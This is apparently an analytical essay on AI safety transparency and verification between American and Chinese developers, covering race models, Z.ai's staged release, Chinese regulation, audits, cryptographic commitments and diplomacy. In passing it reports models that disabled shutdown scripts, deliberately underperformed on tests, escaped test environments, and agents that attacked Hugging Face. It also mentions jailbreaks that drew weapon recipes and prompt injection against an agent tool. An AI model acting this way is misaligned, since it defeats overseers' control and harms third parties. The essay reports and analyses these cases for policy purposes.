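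Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. The researchers believe that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented the race.

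Their example of dangerous public information is the space race, which the United States joined in earnest after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The two examples illustrate the model but hardly test it. Both involve the same countries in the same month, yet the gap between the countries counts as large in one example and small in the other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues address Hashim's worry more directly when they let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They assume that autocracies mind it less, partly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. This is nearly a formal version of the "but China" objection, and it depends on autocracies actually minding a disaster less. If Chinese leaders fear a disaster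 as much as American leaders do, but Americans don't believe it, American developers could be cutting corners because they wrongly expect Chinese developers to do so.

Another of their extensions assumes that the losing side can also cause a disaster. This fits AI better than the basic model, since a company with the second-best AI system can still release something dangerous. Both states then spend less on safety, because each benefits less from its own care.

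### When a safer technology invites more risk

A developer that hears about a new safety method might release a model it would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster after getting better brakes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines how it could affect a race between two states.

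The states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each round they can wait, deploy the most powerful version they can build, or, if they know enough, deploy a weaker version that they understand better. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology without risk, but its rival may win first. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing.

In one worked case, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If each full-power deployment carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can hold off, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy at full power immediately. The draft's settings imply that cutting the risk per deployment from 22% to 16% would raise the chance of the race ending in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Further cuts would lower that chance, but even at 8% per deployment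 it would be about 9%.

The result depends on how restrained the states were before the improvement. If enmity is high, they are often already deploying their most powerful versions, so making those versions safer simply reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues therefore don't advise against sharing safety research in general, but suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share it until they can reduce the risk substantially.

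Most AI companies are already releasing powerful models, so better safeguards will usually lower the risk. Risk compensation is a bigger concern for the models they hold back. For example, a developer might keep an unusually dangerous model's weights private, then release them because it has found a way to train in stronger refusals. The new method could then increase the danger, since users can remove those refusals.

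The same model complicates the case for chip export controls. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that isn't very capable tends not to use a risky technology until it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is closer to the leader, it may cut corners on safety for a chance to win. Export controls might therefore make Chinese developers more cautious if they fell far behind, but reckless if they fell only slightly behind. Doubts about DeepSeek's testing may strengthen the political case for the controls, but they aren't evidence of which effect the controls would have.

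### What a safety report gives away

Information about capability can intensify a race and evidence of caution can calm it, so a developer would ideally publish only the evidence of caution. This is difficult because a dangerous-capability evaluation measures capability. If a company reports that its model can almost build a working cyberattack, rivals learn how strong the model is as well as that the company ran the test.

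| What a developer publishes | What rivals learn about its caution | What they learn about its capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of cyberattack or biology | It ran the tests | A great deal |
| Results of attacks on its safeguards | It tried to break them | Usually little |
| Who can stop a release, and on what grounds | It has a procedure, though perhaps an unused one | Almost nothing |
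| A release delayed for safety reasons | It gave up some time | The model is strong enough to worry its maker |

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it announced both a plan to delay releasing the weights and the model's scores on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. Three days later, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. Z.ai's planned delay hadn't removed his concern about such models.

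Rivals can also misread caution. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another, and that diplomacy can't entirely prevent such mistakes. For example, Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and said it had been working with several security teams in China. Z.ai may have seen this as a sensible way to find flaws before criminals did, but a suspicious American official could see it as giving Chinese hackers a head start.

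### Z.ai's promises and what they cost

A rival should give more weight to a signal of caution if a careless company would be unwilling to copy it. Signing a declaration is a weak signal because a company can advertise its promise without keeping it. Z.ai told investors in its prospectus that it was the only Chinese company to have signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, but an accountability tracker found no evidence by the February 2025 deadline that Z.ai had carried out the commitments in any of their five areas.

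Z.ai gave up more by staging the release of GLM-5.3. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes a plan in which selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings, other developers would then get access through an API, and the weights would follow after safety tests and red-teaming. Inferential Gap knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release because of safety concerns. Z.ai kept this promise by holding the weights back for two weeks to evaluate the model with its partners.

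The sacrifice was still small. Z.ai could keep earning money from GLM-5.3 during the delay because customers could already use it through the company's coding services. Moonshot had released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, a delay that Inferential Gap attributes to technical reasons. Z.ai therefore waited only about three days longer than a competitor that wasn't claiming to be cautious.

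Z.ai's launch post also gave the length of the delay in advance. A careless company would lose little by copying a fixed two-week delay, even if it planned to ignore the test results. It would be much less willing to promise to keep the weights private until the model passed. Inferential Gap prefers the policy of Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that doesn't treat releasing the weights as the automatic final stage. Z.ai also didn't say whether its tests would include removing the model's trained refusals.

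Z.ai's account of the danger is open to doubt. On its model page for *GLM-5.3*, the company lists "emergent cyber capability" among the improvements and writes that this ability developed faster than it had expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai may have been surprised by how well the training worked, but it was trying to improve this ability. It might also have expected criticism if it released a stronger model without a pause, because NIST had reported that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits.

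Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie made a much larger promise in an internal letter of July 11, announcing plans to commit resources "on the order of ten billion" to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its answers. Inferential Gap, which quotes the letter in translation, assumes that Tang meant yuan, which would make the sum about $1.5 billion. That would be more than a third of the roughly $4 billion Z.ai was then raising from investors.

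Spending that much would be hard to fake, but announcing it is easy. Tang wrote after a volatile week for Z.ai's shares, and he also had to use the letter to persuade staff and investors that long-term research should come before quick revenue. Interpretability might also help Z.ai build more capable models, which could give even a company with no interest in safety a reason to fund it.

Inferential Gap proposes judging whether Z.ai means it by how much the company discloses about its safety tests when it releases the weights, and by whether it hires many interpretability researchers. Its disclosure looks poor, since by mid-September SemiAnalysis had found no full set of public dangerous-capability tests for some companies, including Z.ai. The hiring will take longer to judge, because a research team needs time to form and produce work that outsiders can examine.

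American policy makes it harder for Z.ai to reassure anyone in the meantime. In 2025, the United States put the company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Inferential Gap argues that the listing discourages Western organisations from including Z.ai in safety discussions and joint research, because they fear legal trouble and bad publicity.

### Would better reports slow anyone down?

Perhaps company and government leaders race for reasons that no safety report would change, as in the version of the game where racing alone has a payoff of 5. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic provide some evidence for this, since they can read each other's published system cards yet compete as hard as any two developers. Labenz says that Anthropic dropped the firmest commitments in its safety framework because it feared that stopping would hand the future to the "bad guys", who might be OpenAI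 or China. If OpenAI's published safety work couldn't reassure Anthropic, a system card from DeepSeek probably wouldn't either.

But a system card describes tests of a model that a company has already built. To be careful in the game, a developer needs to know what its rival will do next, especially whether it would wait if a test went badly. OpenAI could document every test perfectly without giving Anthropic any reason to think it would wait. The race between them therefore doesn't prove that reassurance is useless, because neither has received reassurance about what the other will do next, which would matter most.

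Some reasons for restricting China have little to do with how carefully its companies test their models. Stafford and colleagues note that the United States tightened its chip controls in 2022 partly to keep the Chinese military from developing new weapons systems. A flawless safety report from DeepSeek wouldn't address that concern, and might add to it by showing how capable Chinese models had become. Inferential Gap also suggests that some Americans find it convenient to assume that China neglects AI safety, because this helps them justify American dominance or deregulation. People with those motives will probably find fault with whatever evidence China produces.

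If racing is a state's better option whatever its rival does, governments would have to change the incentives. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain that would do this, in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without an outside enforcer, but only in some circumstances. Each side would still want a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

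Reassurance could have more influence on people who aren't racing. The first version of the game describes a legislator who favours mandatory safety tests but worries about falling behind China much better than it describes a chief executive with a product to launch. Evidence of Chinese caution might change that legislator's vote, even if it didn't affect OpenAI's release schedule.

Tang's letter suggests that visible caution can also influence a competitor. He cited the delayed public release of the world's leading models, and public warnings from the heads of the companies that built them, as reasons for Z.ai to take safety seriously. He may have been telling investors what they wanted to hear, and he might have funded the research anyway. But he could cite the delays only because the companies had publicly explained them.

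## Checking safety work without publishing it

A developer that won't publish its safety test results can still give them to a regulator or let an outside reviewer read them in confidence. It can also use cryptography to fix a report's contents now and reveal them later, or let a tester examine its model inside hardware that keeps the model hidden. These methods all reveal less to competitors than a published report would, but they leave most people relying on someone else's judgement. The need for outside checks extends beyond China. Brundage (2026), on auditing frontier developers, finds that outsiders can't reliably judge whether leading companies' safety and security claims are accurate.

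### What Chinese companies must show the state

A Chinese company must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a public chatbot in China. China Media Project describes the safety standards the company must meet, which were due to take effect in November 2025. The developer must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content the service offers, and update it at least once a month. It must also have safeguards against 31 listed risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Some of the other risks would be familiar to a Western developer.

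Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments helped with these standards, so those companies may have had this sort of question bank in mind when they promised to red-team their models.

The state's requirements seem to affect how models behave. Alex Colville, then a researcher at China Media Project, asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 named none and described the government's support for ethnic cultures instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government initiatives. Colville reached R1-0528 through another company's service, so its answer probably came from its training rather than a filter DeepSeek had added. DeepSeek evidently made the model cautious about politics in a way that survived the release of its weights, though Colville didn't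 try the kind of jailbreak that defeated its other refusals in CAISI's tests.

Confidential checks by a state can therefore matter even if the public never sees the paperwork, but their value depends on what the state checks for. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises a conversation in which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains that Chinese rules on frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government promptly. A completed filing is therefore poor evidence that a company tested whether its model could help with a biological attack.

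In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out that the regulator can also inspect a model's training data and algorithms. But these rules apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They don't seem to cover models that a company uses only in-house, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this kind of internal use.

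### Incidents and software flaws

Under the 2025 reporting rules, the Chinese state should find out if a developer's agents break into another company. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards, also published guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. However, the guidelines don't explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

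An official who receives such a report can warn other developers without naming the company, which would preserve much of the spillover described earlier. Chinese agencies issue public warnings about AI. In early 2026, many people in China began using OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent act on their computers. AI Safety in China reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned about insecure versions on February 5. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the program leak data. The Ministry of State Security then issued a manual on using it safely, which drew more than a million views on one social network.

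But OpenClaw was already a public problem, and warning people about it embarrassed no particular Chinese AI company. An agency that learned of an escape from DeepSeek's servers might be less willing to disclose it, and a developer in California would have no right to be told.

Z.ai's withdrawn list of software flaws raises the same issue. Reporting a newly found flaw to an official body before making it public can be responsible, since it gives the software's maker time to fix it. But if Z.ai's list contained only flaws that were already public, as the company said, taking it down protected nobody from a new attack. Some foreign security teams will also suspect that Chinese intelligence now sees GLM-5.3's findings first.

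Chinese experts criticise secrecy too. On September 30, 2026, Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in a Communist Party newspaper for officials that AI could cause a catastrophe comparable to Chernobyl. Colville reports that Zeng listed covering up problems in "information silos" among the habits that would eventually lead to such a disaster.

### What the new Chinese framework leaves voluntary

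Chinese authorities clearly know about the dangers that filing does not address. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released a new edition of its guidance on AI risks on September 14, 2026, after drafting it with research institutes and companies under the internet regulator's direction. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that deliberately did worse after recognising a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment into real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done two months before its release.

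TC260 criticizes both closed and open models. It says that the developer of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, by rules that outsiders find hard to audit, and that users of an open model can remove the safeguards. The first criticism applies mostly to American companies and the second mostly to Chinese ones. TC260 also wants public oversight to help govern AI, alongside regulation and industry self-discipline, but the public can't oversee tests it doesn't know about.

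Zhao notes that the framework advises developers to check safety during training, but it is only guidance and gives independent evaluators no legal right to observe that training. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also described the framework's contents as recommendations. A company could ignore the advice on deceptive models and still complete its filing.

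That may change. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous edition wasn't binding but could preview technical standards and perhaps regulation. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. His laboratory has published its own risk tests, so he at least knows what a demanding standard would contain.

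### Test results without names

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests Chinese models and publishes the results, mostly without saying which model got which result. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

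AI Safety in China reports that when testers without expertise asked for attack software, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

These figures are fairly believable because a Chinese government body had no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad. They also show that more testing happens in China than you would guess from companies' own publications. The ministry can see which developers have a problem, and a developer can presumably compare itself with the rest. But because the results are anonymous, customers can't use them to avoid a dangerous model, and foreign governments can't tell whether a particular company has improved.

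Outsiders may learn little from a safety finding about an unnamed model. CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to provoke it. The rate tripled, but that could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, and outsiders can't repeat the test to find out without knowing which model it was.

Anonymity may persuade companies to take part. CAICT recruits them with an industry alliance. In 2026 it invited companies to register models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. If CAICT named every failure, companies might register only models they expected to pass.

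The tests have also revealed little about the most severe risks. CAICT observed in November 2025 that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Its report that month didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and Concordia AI couldn't tell when CAICT would test for the rest.

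### What an outside reviewer can add

A reviewer who reads a developer's unpublished work can tell the public whether it supports the published conclusions. In 2025 METR did this for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model would secretly work against the people using it. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version but let METR read them. METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but doubted some of the argument and evidence.

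Readers of both documents could reasonably conclude that the missing passages contained nothing that overturned the result. They also learned where the reasoning was weak, which Anthropic had less incentive to point out. They still had to trust that Anthropic had given METR everything relevant, since a reviewer can't easily discover an experiment that was left out of the report.

An inquiry into an incident can go deeper because the reviewers start from something that went wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another American safety organisation, both published reports on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in August 2026. Hugging Face could describe the break-in from its own side, but METR could also study how the agents reasoned and worked together, and so suggest why they attacked. OpenAI had a reason to cooperate by then, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. Reviewers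 would find it much harder to get that kind of access to a failure nobody outside the company had noticed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more continuous arrangement in September 2026. An independent evaluator would work inside the company with about the same access as an employee, follow models through training, and test whether they had crossed agreed danger thresholds. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. American regulation doesn't require it, so the companies will largely decide how much their evaluators can see.

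These evaluators could cover much of what tests of a finished product miss, including abandoned models and in-house agents. They could also notice if managers ignored an alarming result. Their presence would reassure outsiders only if they were free to publish a warning and could keep their access afterward. People who work in an office for months also tend to adopt its assumptions, so a company might do better to rotate its evaluators.

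Zhao says Chinese rules give outside evaluators no comparable role. Z.ai came closest by letting security partners examine GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, but it chose the partners itself. A Chinese company that wanted METR's endorsement would also have to show sensitive work to an American organisation, which might alarm the Chinese government.

### Committing to a report before showing it

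A developer can prove that a safety report existed on a certain date without letting anyone read it. Cryptographers call the method a commitment. If DeepSeek had tested V3.2 before launch, it could have used one as follows:

1. DeepSeek saves the finished report as a computer file and adds a long random number to it.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With the common function SHA-256, the string is 64 characters long. Changing a single comma in the report would produce a completely different string.
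3. DeepSeek publishes the string, called a hash, before December 1, 2025, somewhere that reliably records the date.
4. Months later, it gives an auditor the file, including the random number. The auditor repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the published hash.

Nobody can practically reconstruct the report from its hash or write a different report with the same hash. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the file contained only the word "passed" or "failed", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched.

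If DeepSeek had published such a hash before releasing V3.2, an auditor could now confirm that it had a test report by then, which would settle one of Hashim's doubts. Publishing the hash would have taken almost no money or effort and revealed nothing to rivals about the model's abilities, unlike most of the signals of caution discussed above.

Publishing a hash of a safety report wouldn't show that the tests were any good. Nobody can tell from a hash whether the report is careful, careless or blank. A company could also write ten versions of a report, publish a hash of each and later reveal only the version that suited it. An auditor can prevent this by requiring the company to label each hash with the model's name and reveal every version.

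The company could go further and commit to its test plan before running the tests. The plan would contain the questions and the score at which the company would hold the model back. The company couldn't then quietly raise that threshold after seeing a bad result.

Commitments also make it easier to check a large set of records by sampling. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 test conversations and commits to all of them before it knows which ones an auditor will choose. If it has doctored 50, an auditor who picks 60 at random has about a 96% chance of drawing at least one. If it has doctored only five, the chance falls to about 27%. The auditor would still have to recognise a doctored conversation, for instance by putting the same questions to the model again. Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread doctoring, but it may miss a few doctored conversations in which the model did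 something alarming, and it can't reveal any that the company deleted before committing.

Until someone opens the file, the public knows only that the company has committed to something, but even that could be useful. In Dye's model of disclosure, a silent company can pass for one that has nothing to disclose. A company that has published a hash labelled as its biology test for a particular model can no longer do that. If it later refuses to let any auditor see the file, people can reasonably assume that the report is bad or was never real.

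### Testing a model that nobody can see

Sometimes neither the tester nor the developer wants to show the other its material. A government institute with a difficult biology test may not want the developer to see the questions, which could end up in the model's training data or help someone plan an attack. The developer of a closed model doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. If the institute sends its questions through the developer's ordinary service, the developer can read them, and the institute can't be sure which model is answering.

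Secure hardware offers a way around this. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory they encrypt so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The developer and the institute agree on a testing program, then the developer sends in its encrypted weights and the institute sends in its encrypted questions. The chip runs the test and releases only the agreed output, perhaps a single score. It also signs a statement of which program and model it ran, using a key the manufacturer built in.

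The signed statement can include a hash of the weights, which would be especially helpful for Chinese developers. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could hash their copy to confirm that it was the model the institute tested. Users of a closed model can't do this, because they never hold the weights.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype called Attestable Audits and used it to run ordinary benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Frontier models are harder to test this way because they run on many chips at once, and all of those chips and the connections between them need protection. Agents are even harder to test in isolation because they may need to use other software or reach the internet.

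The hardware isn't fully secure either. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems and could use them to make unprotected Nvidia hardware look protected. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. Running the test in a guarded, neutral building would help, but everyone would then have to trust the guards.

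Secrecy can also make the test worse. An evaluator who sees only the final score can't tell whether the model misunderstood the instructions or deliberately underperformed. Letting the evaluator read the conversations would help, but could reveal things the developer wanted to hide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, July 2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluations among the research still to be done.

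### Whether a foreign government would believe it

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has said the United States could not check whether China kept any promise about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to AP's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The methods above could verify some things, but nearly all still require trust in a person or an institution.

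An example with invented numbers shows how much that trust matters. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 60% chance that a Chinese company's tests are sound, and the Chinese regulator then approves them. An honest regulator would approve all sound tests and, by mistake, 10% of unsound ones. A regulator that merely protects Chinese companies would approve all tests.

| Official's confidence that the regulator is honest | Estimate that the tests are sound, after approval |
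|---|---|
| 100% | 94% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 0% | 60% |

An official who thinks the regulator is equally likely to be honest or protective learns only a little from its approval. If a second reviewer whom the official trusts equally examined the company independently and also approved, the estimate would rise from 73% to 83%. The estimate would hardly change if the second reviewer had only read the first one's paperwork. A Chinese company might therefore gain more from adding a reviewer in Singapore than from getting another certificate in Beijing.

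Chinese officials have the same problem with American checks, whether from CAISI, which is part of the US government, or from METR, which is independent. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, supports exchanging methods for evaluating and red-teaming models, but she says China would not accept being absorbed into compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US" (AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

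Secure hardware doesn't avoid this dispute, because both sides would have to trust whoever made the chips. The best-known secure processors come from American companies, and China's TC260 lists hidden back doors in chips among the risks of AI. If a test ran on Chinese chips instead, American officials would have the same worry. Chinese companies are also turning to domestic chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that they had ordered few of the Nvidia processors they were allowed to buy.

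Governments have less reason to distrust a commitment, since any of them can calculate the hash itself. But somebody still has to read the report and judge the tests. The most promising arrangement is probably a joint review, or two reviews of the same evidence by people whom different governments trust. Zhou Bowen suggested a step towards this in March 2026, when he called for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. They would first have to agree on what a good evaluation looks like.

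### The US–China talks

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss this. They held talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but then stopped formal discussions of AI risk for two years. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume them. Bessent first described their purpose as keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, which requires less trust than inspecting each other's companies.

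The two sides held their first meeting shortly before Xi visited Washington that September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). During the visit, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Indian Express opinion article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* describes such warnings as the most feasible kind of cooperation. Neither country wants the other to mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack.

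A warning would also be unusually credible, because a government has little to gain by inventing an embarrassing failure of its own. But if Beijing sent no warnings for a year, Washington couldn't tell whether nothing had happened, the developers hadn't told Beijing, or Beijing had withheld what it knew.

On November 10 Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had argued in July that sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, could be among the most valuable results of the talks. Such an exchange could improve private testing in both countries without exposing any company's results, but American officials wouldn't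 learn from it whether DeepSeek had used the methods.

A week later, public statements still didn't say who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 19, as Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details were still expected to be settled in the coming days. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit that he opposed any global regulation that might stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

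Bessent, describing the Shenzhen meeting in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), emphasised an agreement that humans must be involved in any major military action. He also said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The article doesn't mention any progress on the warning channel. The presidents were due to meet once more at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

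Some American analysts expect little from the talks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety unless Washington combines a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* focuses more on whether the two governments have the staff and authority to follow through. Each needs agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they learn, or the presidents' agreement will produce only a communication channel. The United States already has CAISI to test models. CAICT could do the same for China, but it would first have to run the frontier tests it has added to its list and be willing to tell a foreign government which model had failed.

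## Whether public transparency is a fair demand

A developer could show its safety work to every reviewer and regulator who asked and still publish none of it. Some people want it to publish because they think transparency lowers risk. Others think a company owes an explanation to the people it puts at risk, even if the explanation changes nothing. Both reasons usually support publishing, but if a developer is already careful, publishing may not lower risk much, and the case for it then rests mainly on the second reason.

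### A safe developer that explains nothing

Suppose a company with excellent tests checks a new model for every dangerous ability its staff can think of, removes the ones that worry them, and tries for months to restore them without success. The company correctly concludes that the model will never help anyone cause a catastrophe. It then releases the weights publicly and refuses to answer questions.

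If transparency matters only because it lowers risk, this company has done little wrong. A report wouldn't make the model safer. Other developers might learn something from it, but companies don't generally have to share everything useful they know.

The company's silence helps careless developers pass for safe ones. But if other safe developers stayed silent, careless ones could still pass for safe even after the company published a report, so the company can fairly reply that its own report would achieve little.

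The claim that people are owed an explanation depends less on results. If a surgeon operates without asking a patient who could have answered, the surgeon wrongs that patient even if the operation succeeds. The people an AI release might harm haven't agreed to it either. But a developer can't ask eight billion people, and if each of them had a veto, nobody could release anything.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts by presuming that people have a right not to have others put them at risk. Nobody could drive a car if that right were absolute, so he allows an exception when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each also benefits from being able to drive.

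A farmer in Kenya who has never used DeepSeek's V3.2 could catch a disease if a model like it helped someone release a pathogen. She might also benefit from cheap software that someone built on the model. Neither she nor anyone acting for her can judge whether the benefit is worth the risk without some idea of how large the risk is, though Hansson's exception is not itself a rule about publishing test results.

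That is a reasonable complaint against most silent developers. It is weaker against the imagined company, which puts the farmer at almost no risk, so the remaining complaint is mainly about power. In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. The farmer is in a similar but much milder position, because her safety depends on a few people in Hangzhou or San Francisco whom she can't influence.

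This complaint holds even if the developer is safe, but it is an odd argument for publication, because a slave who could read his master's diary would still be a slave. The farmer needs someone who can stop a dangerous release on her behalf, and a published report helps only if it leads a government, a court or the company's customers to act.

### What readers can do with a report

In her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned against expecting too much from openness. She argued that a society should want people to trust those who deserve it, not simply to trust more. Transparency removes secrecy without removing deception, and people who know the public will read their words may write more evasively. To judge whom to trust, people need information they can check and a chance to question whoever provides it.

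By this standard, the imagined company is trustworthy, but anyone who trusts it is right only by luck. A careless company with a polished system card gives people a reason to trust it even though it is untrustworthy. O'Neill's argument supports a demand for evidence that somebody competent can assess, so a 200-page document that nobody can check wouldn't satisfy it.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), their paper on holding algorithms accountable. One is that people can see inside a system without understanding it. V3.2 is an example, since anyone can download its parameters but nobody can identify a dangerous ability by reading them. Ananny and Crawford also note that an organisation can hide an important fact among a mass of documents, that disclosure can leave checking to individuals who have no time for it, and that exposing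 a fault changes little if nobody has the power to punish it.

These are good reasons not to rely on publication alone, but they don't show that outsiders would be better off knowing less. The Kenyan farmer won't read a system card, but METR or a university in Nairobi might. Publication also lets people check a company's work without its permission, as CAISI did with Z.ai's coding scores, whereas a confidential reviewer has to be invited by the company.

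### The claim of people abroad

Foreigners have a particular reason to ask for published evidence. A Chinese company, for example, answers to Chinese regulators, who aren't accountable to people in other countries. Nathan Labenz thinks China's government gives too little thought to what its companies' open-weight releases might do in countries that couldn't contain them. On The Cognitive Revolution, he singled out biological risk, which could eventually harm China too.

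Chinese regulators' attention doesn't reliably protect people abroad. China Media Project reports that its staff got DeepSeek's R1 to explain in English how to make several weapons, poisons and drugs, and that Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max also gave them detailed recipes. They needed about five minutes. Some of their tests were on DeepSeek's own website, where the company's filters were presumably running. OpenAI closed their accounts after they tried one of the same prompts. The staff judged for themselves that the instructions were accurate, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it agrees with what CAISI and FAR.AI found.

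People in China can make the same complaint about American companies. Someone in Chengdu has no say in how OpenAI contains its agents, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can do damage elsewhere before a company releases them. Open weights make the risk harder to reverse, but a company can endanger foreigners without publishing its weights.

### What the companies promised

If a company has promised to publish a document, people can fairly demand it without first proving that publishing it would make anyone safer.

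At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government (2024) named Zhipu, now Z.ai, as the signatory from China. The organisers had also approached other Chinese companies, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). That December, seventeen Chinese companies signed separate domestic commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds English copies of both: *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

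| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen at first, including Zhipu, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Seventeen, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei |
| What they will tell the public | A safety framework for severe risks, how they carry it out, and what their models can and can't do | Their safety measures, what their models can and can't do, and potential risks |
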